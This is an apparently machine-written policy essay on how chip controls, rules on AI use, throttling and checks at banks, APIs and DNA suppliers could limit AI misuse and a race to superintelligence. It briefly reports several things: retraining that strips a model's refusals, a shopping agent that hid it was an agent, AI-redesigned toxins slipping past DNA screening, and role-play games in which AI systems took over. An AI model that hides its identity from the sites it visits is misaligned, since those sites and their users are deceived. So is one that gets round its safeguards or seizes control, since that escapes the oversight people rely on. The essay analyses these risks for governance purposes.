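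According to the paper, these rules don't restrict what people build or how they deploy it. They would mainly give governments better records. The first rule would also miss the retraining that removes a model's refusals, because that takes so little computation. Gomes criticises the European Union's rules for the same gap. The second rule is hard to reconcile with openness, because downloading a model means copying it. For the most capable models, it would in effect be a restriction on release.

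Gomes compares the slow replacement of old chips to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which reduced the harm gradually as new cars replaced old ones. The analogy works for harms that grow with the number of chips, but works badly for harms that one server is enough to cause.

The paper is more convincing when it says that no single kind of control is sufficient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly expects people to get round any single point of control. It proposes combining limits on training compute with checks on who uses leading models through the cloud, and with limits on which requests they can make and how many. Most of these measures are software restrictions, and they work only while the model stays on somebody's server.

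### Which harms need many chips

How much a chip control can limit misuse depends on how much inference the harm requires. The table gives a rough comparison, assuming that one server with eight H200s can run 50 agents at once, each writing 20 tokens per second. The last column shows what would happen if throttling cut every chip's speed by 80%.

| Use | At full speed | With throttling |
|---|---|---|
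| One dangerous answer of 5,000 tokens | 4 minutes on part of a server | 21 minutes |
| A hacking operation with 50 agents | 8 chips for a week | 8 chips for five weeks, or 40 for one |
| A million agents working continuously | 160,000 chips | 800,000 chips |

Chip controls do almost nothing to stop someone from getting a dangerous answer out of a model. If a model can explain how to make a weapon, the person asking needs only a few minutes on a server, or on a desktop if a small model can answer. Removing the knowledge from the model before release, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, offers far more protection against this kind of misuse.

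Throttling makes the hacking operation need a server for longer, which gives investigators a better chance of finding it, particularly if the hackers rent the chips. But an order for eight chips is unremarkable, and a cloud company that monitors only power use can tell only that the chips are running inference. Throttling could give the victims an extra month to notice an intrusion, but only if somebody was already suspicious enough to trigger the throttling. The gain would be smaller against intruders who already work slowly to avoid attention.

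Running a million agents, however, would take 160,000 chips, five times as many as the 90-day training run, and the servers would draw about 200 megawatts. Even if each server could run ten times as many agents as assumed here, the agents would need 16,000 chips. No ordinary criminal could assemble that many, and inspectors looking for training clusters would find these too. A state might be able to obtain 160,000, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 is about four times that.

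## What do evadable rules still achieve, and what would hardware controls cost?

A rule on AI use that some people can break still changes what others do, and most AI use goes through companies with a lot to lose by breaking it. Plan A estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres. If so, a rule that binds the owners and business customers of those data centres covers most use, even if it misses every private server. Most chip controls don't reach a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on eight chips. Rules on use still apply, but the fraudster can break them.

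### Digital rules that anyone could get round

Companies often obey foreign rules that nobody is likely to enforce against them. When the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, many American local newspapers had no European office and little reason to fear a European regulator. Two months later, more than 1,000 American news sites were still blocking European readers, according to the journalism site Nieman Lab. Readers could get past the block with a VPN, which makes a visitor seem to be in another country, but reading a local newspaper is rarely worth that effort.

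Astral Codex Ten suggests that blocks on foreign AI services would make little difference to users, because people who can't get around them couldn't have run an open-weight model anyway. This leaves out hosting companies, which run open-weight models for people who lack the skill, though a government can give those companies orders too.

Blocking pirate sites has had mixed results. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British internet users after courts ordered internet providers to block such sites. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites and didn't use legal services more. After providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription services 7–12% more. An order to remove one model from one hosting site would probably achieve as little as the Pirate Bay block. Even a broad block would be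 less effective against the copying of AI models than of films, because a pirate has to come back for each new film, while someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can use it for years.

American limits on encryption exports are the most discouraging precedent. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export software only if its encryption was weak, often with keys of 40 bits. Netscape complied by giving foreign users a weaker version of its web browser, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of its 40-bit keys in eight days. People who wanted strong encryption could use PGP, a free program that had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The US government largely lifted the limits in 2000. Fifteen years later, researchers found that about a quarter of secure web servers still accepted the weakened encryption, which gave attackers a way to spy on visitors. The limits restricted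 ordinary companies much more than the foreign governments and criminals that worried US officials, and they made honest users less secure.

Compliance by large companies therefore helps mainly when those companies could cause the harm themselves, as is true of many AI harms. For example, rules can help stop a bank from letting a model reject loan applicants unfairly, or a hospital from letting an agent change records without approval, because such organisations tend to obey rules.

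A rule also gives victims and regulators grounds to sue. In March 2026 a judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon's site, where it had been hiding that it was an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites the case as a sign that websites will want to know when an agent is visiting.

A lawsuit needs a defendant. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that courts have dealt with non-human legal persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, but always through human officeholders whom they could question, prosecute or replace. Rajagopalan adds that an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person behind it. AI Frontiers recommends registering agents and giving them IDs so that investigators can trace harm to somebody, though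 the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents is still missing. Fraudsters wouldn't register, but their agents would become less useful if enough websites refused agents without an ID.

### Controls where agents act

An AI agent has to go through somebody else's system to buy something, make a phone call or post on a social network. Desai, who teaches business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, argue that these systems already constrain AI agents, in some respects more strictly than the law constrains human agents. To change another company's records, a program usually has to send a request that the company's API accepts, often with a key tied to an account. The company can refuse the request regardless of which model or scaffold produced it.

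In one example, a historian named Marla asks an agent to buy references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that competing pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million, as happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. The agent orders it with Marla's card details, but when the seller's system requests payment, the card company declines because the price exceeds her credit limit. For smaller mistakes, Marla can ask her bank to alert her to any payment above $250, and she can dispute a charge afterwards.

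A credit limit is a crude safeguard, since an agent with a $10,000 limit could still spend $9,000 on a book. But sellers and card companies have their own reasons to keep out careless agents. Desai and Riedl expect them to refuse requests from any AI company whose agents cause too many returns or disputed charges.

The argument also applies to some deliberate misuse. Suppose an agent's plan includes phoning in a bomb threat. The most common calling services that software can use, such as Twilio, require an authenticated account, and a paid service also ties the user to a means of payment. Social networks limit how many requests an account can make, so someone who wants to post as thousands of invented people needs many accounts. Desai and Riedl accept that a determined offender can disguise those accounts, but using an agent doesn't spare the offender that work.

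This argument is weaker for agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard or its command line. OpenClaw, an agent program that had two million weekly users in early 2026, runs on the user's own machine and can carry out any command its user could type. Such an agent can use the same web pages as a person, so it doesn't need an API made for software, but it still has to log in and pay.

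For harms that require no account, such as writing defamation, Desai and Riedl rely on the model being trained to refuse. They consider this a strong barrier because bypassing it takes considerable skill. That may be true of a hosted model, but once someone shares a version of an open-weight model without refusals, others can use it without that skill.

Checks on physical supplies can stop some much more serious harms. A person who has instructions for making a dangerous virus still needs the genetic material, and many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has its members compare orders with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. It says its members have about 80% of world gene synthesis capacity. The checks work the same way whether the design came from an AI model or a textbook.

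DNA screening has gaps because suppliers outside the group may not screen at all. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft also reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could evade the screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

### What strict hardware control would involve

Plan A mainly addresses a danger that no bank or DNA company could stop. AI Futures Project fears that companies will soon build superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every mental task) before anyone knows how to control it. In the scenario it published, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

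Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need further permission to resell chips. The two governments would use sales records and electricity use to locate existing chips, and could find about 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten. Each would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could audit. Companies would have to publish how they train their models. After 2030, neither country would let large companies train new open-weight models, though nobody would search for copies of the old ones.

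Each country would also be able to halt the other's new chips. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo described American chips that stop unless they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips that need one from the United States. In case someone hacked such a switch, he also described having the two countries build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its homeland.

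The threat of destruction addresses a danger the deal itself would create. Both countries would keep adding chips while the deal lasted, so if it collapsed after four years, a race to superintelligence that might once have taken a year could take a month. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried Plan A, especially if a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept progress slow. Destroying the new chips would return both countries to roughly where they started, but this would require off-switches that worked and somebody willing to use them.

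The equipment for checking compliance would be cheap by comparison. 80,000 Hours gives an initial cost of less than $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. For a $2 billion data centre, the added cost would be $2 million to $20 million.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, propose a stricter halt that could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the upper threshold but only 18 days to reach the lower one.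 Plan A would let AI improve to about the level of the best human experts, whereas the MIRI agreement would ban new training runs even at the scale of gpt-oss, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Plan A would also make companies publish their research so that others can check it and catch up, while the MIRI agreement would restrict research so that nobody finds a way to build superintelligence with fewer chips.

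Even the MIRI agreement would not restrict most private use of existing models. Sixteen H200s, which count as about 16 H100s, could run two copies of a model with two trillion parameters. Scher and colleagues say that controlling inference would take more invasive measures, which is one reason they want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

### Are chip rules a step towards a surveillance state?

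Several critics said that Plan A's chip rules would create a "global panopticon". In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Factories that make them must register and accept inspections, pharmacies have to prove they are secure, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but most people who don't make Xanax hardly notice the rules.

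Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th, and raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of computing power falls by about 30% a year, which would offset that increase in a month or two.

The comparison is convincing for the sale of chips. Few individuals buy $40,000 processors, and inspectors can visit factories and large data centres without entering anyone's home. Alexander adds that hardly anyone objected when the Trump administration introduced several similar rules in January 2026. Chipmakers had to check their customers' identities, for instance, and certify that those customers stored the chips securely.

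But those rules were conditions for selling certain chips to China, and Plan A would regulate domestic buyers too. The existing checks on foreign buyers are also demanding. Fudan University describes American guidance that requires a buyer to show a business record from before October 2022, confirm where its money comes from and establish whether its ultimate owner has links to China or another embargoed country. If Plan A copied these checks, an American start-up founded in 2025 would fail the first.

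The comparison with medicines is less convincing for what happens inside a data centre. No foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy, and an inspector who counts pills learns much less about people than one who can see what a chip is computing. In Plan A's scenario, businesses, politicians and most other people would rely on AI for advice by the 2030s, so anyone who could read the traffic in data centres could learn a great deal about people's private lives.

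Plan A would let data centres that serve customers keep their work private, and it calls for consumer AI services that don't store users' conversations. But the strictest version of this privacy promise would cover at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, and either government could break the promise without giving the other a reason to end the deal.

Alexander answers that people have already lost most of this privacy. OpenAI banned the account of a Canadian mass shooter months before the attack in February 2026, and about a dozen of its employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. Alexander's claim is fair for hosted models, but a person who dislikes such monitoring can still run an open-weight model. Under Plan A, the newest one available would eventually be years old.

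Alexander thinks losing new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom, as would heavier regulation of the chip industry and a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, and the tax would end once manufacturers had redesigned consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI.

### Who would hold the power

Plan A argues that it would spread power out, because once companies had to publish their research, any firm with enough chips could build a model comparable to the leader's. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute. Kokotajlo also rejects the charge that the plan creates a world regulator, arguing that each country would regulate its own companies.

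Alexander is less optimistic, because a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the duty to publish research. The public would then lose a free alternative, and the leading companies would keep their secrets.

Kokotajlo's team has role-played many versions of the future, with people acting as governments, companies and AI systems, and some of these games ended in failures of this kind. Games that began with something like Plan A went much better on average than the others. In one game, however, the AI systems did what people wanted, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. In about two others, governments restricted compute without making companies publish their research. Safety research made little progress, a new administration lifted the limits, and AI systems took over. Because these results come from role-playing by people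 who already worry about AI, they are better evidence of how the plan could fail than of how often it would.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would also create some risk of authoritarianism and mean giving up useful AI, and that it could expose secrets to inspectors. They still consider it safer than an AI race.

Controls may also have to expand to keep working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, keeping the same protection would mean lowering a limit of 16 chips to five after one year and to less than one after three. They think only a draconian verification system could last more than a few years under these conditions, because ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They give this as a reason to restrict research, which would extend control from machines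 to what scientists may study and share. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sees severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Governments might therefore be unable to agree on wider controls even if they became technically necessary.

Getting either plan adopted would be very hard. Plan A puts the chance of it, or something like it, happening at 5–20%. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs doesn't exist. Plan A also has no agreed procedure for deciding when a training run is too dangerous. Experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Kokotajlo expects governments to shout, bargain and threaten, at least at first, which is risky when each side can cripple part of the other's economy.

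Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. He tentatively suggests making leading developers use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which may now take up about half. The rule would need relatively little inspection, because officials would only have to know roughly what each data centre was doing. As another modest step, the think tank IFP recommends that American officials use existing talks with China to prepare verification methods before either side has agreed to any limits.

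### Would the layers fail together?

Chatham House expects an adversary to find it much harder to evade all three of its proposed layers (limits on training compute, limits on requests, and cloud checks) than one or two.

The benefit of having several layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the three layers stops 90% of attempts at misuse. One attempt in 1,000 gets past all three if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten does if the same weakness defeats them all. The table is a rough judgment of how four likely problems would affect the three layers and the checks that banks, websites and DNA companies make when agents use their services.

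| Problem | Training limits | Limits on requests | Cloud checks | Checks where agents act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a dangerous model's weights | Too late for that model | Don't affect people who run their own copy | Don't affect people with their own chips | Still work |
| Washington or Beijing stops enforcing | Fail | Depend on each company | Depend on each company | Mostly still work |
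| An offender uses a front company or stolen identity | Mostly still work | May fail | May fail | Weaker |
| Training needs far fewer chips | Fail gradually | Still work for hosted models | Miss small orders | Still work |

If someone publishes a dangerous model's weights, anyone with a few chips can get round all three layers. The layers also depend heavily on the same governments. Chatham House acknowledges that the controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them, and that rules made by one country alone leave gaps between jurisdictions. American policy on chip exports reversed more than once between 2025 and 2026.

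One layer of controls can also interfere with another. Kokotajlo points out that export controls encourage smuggling, which could prevent a later agreement between the United States and China. China would have to show the United States where all its chips were, and its government might not know where the smuggled ones had gone. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

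Verification methods can also depend on each other. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) lists audits by people, software records and hardware mechanisms among the ways to check what developers do. An auditor who reads only a chip's logs will miss whatever the chip's owner has kept out of them, so the audit adds little protection. A separate sensor on the power cable could reveal a mismatch between the logs and the chip's power use.

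Checks at the point where AI agents act differ most from the other measures because they don't depend on where a model came from or how many chips its user has. The companies that run these checks also often have their own reasons to continue them. A bank may lose money if it pays out on a fraudulent request, so it will keep looking for fraud regardless of US chip policy.
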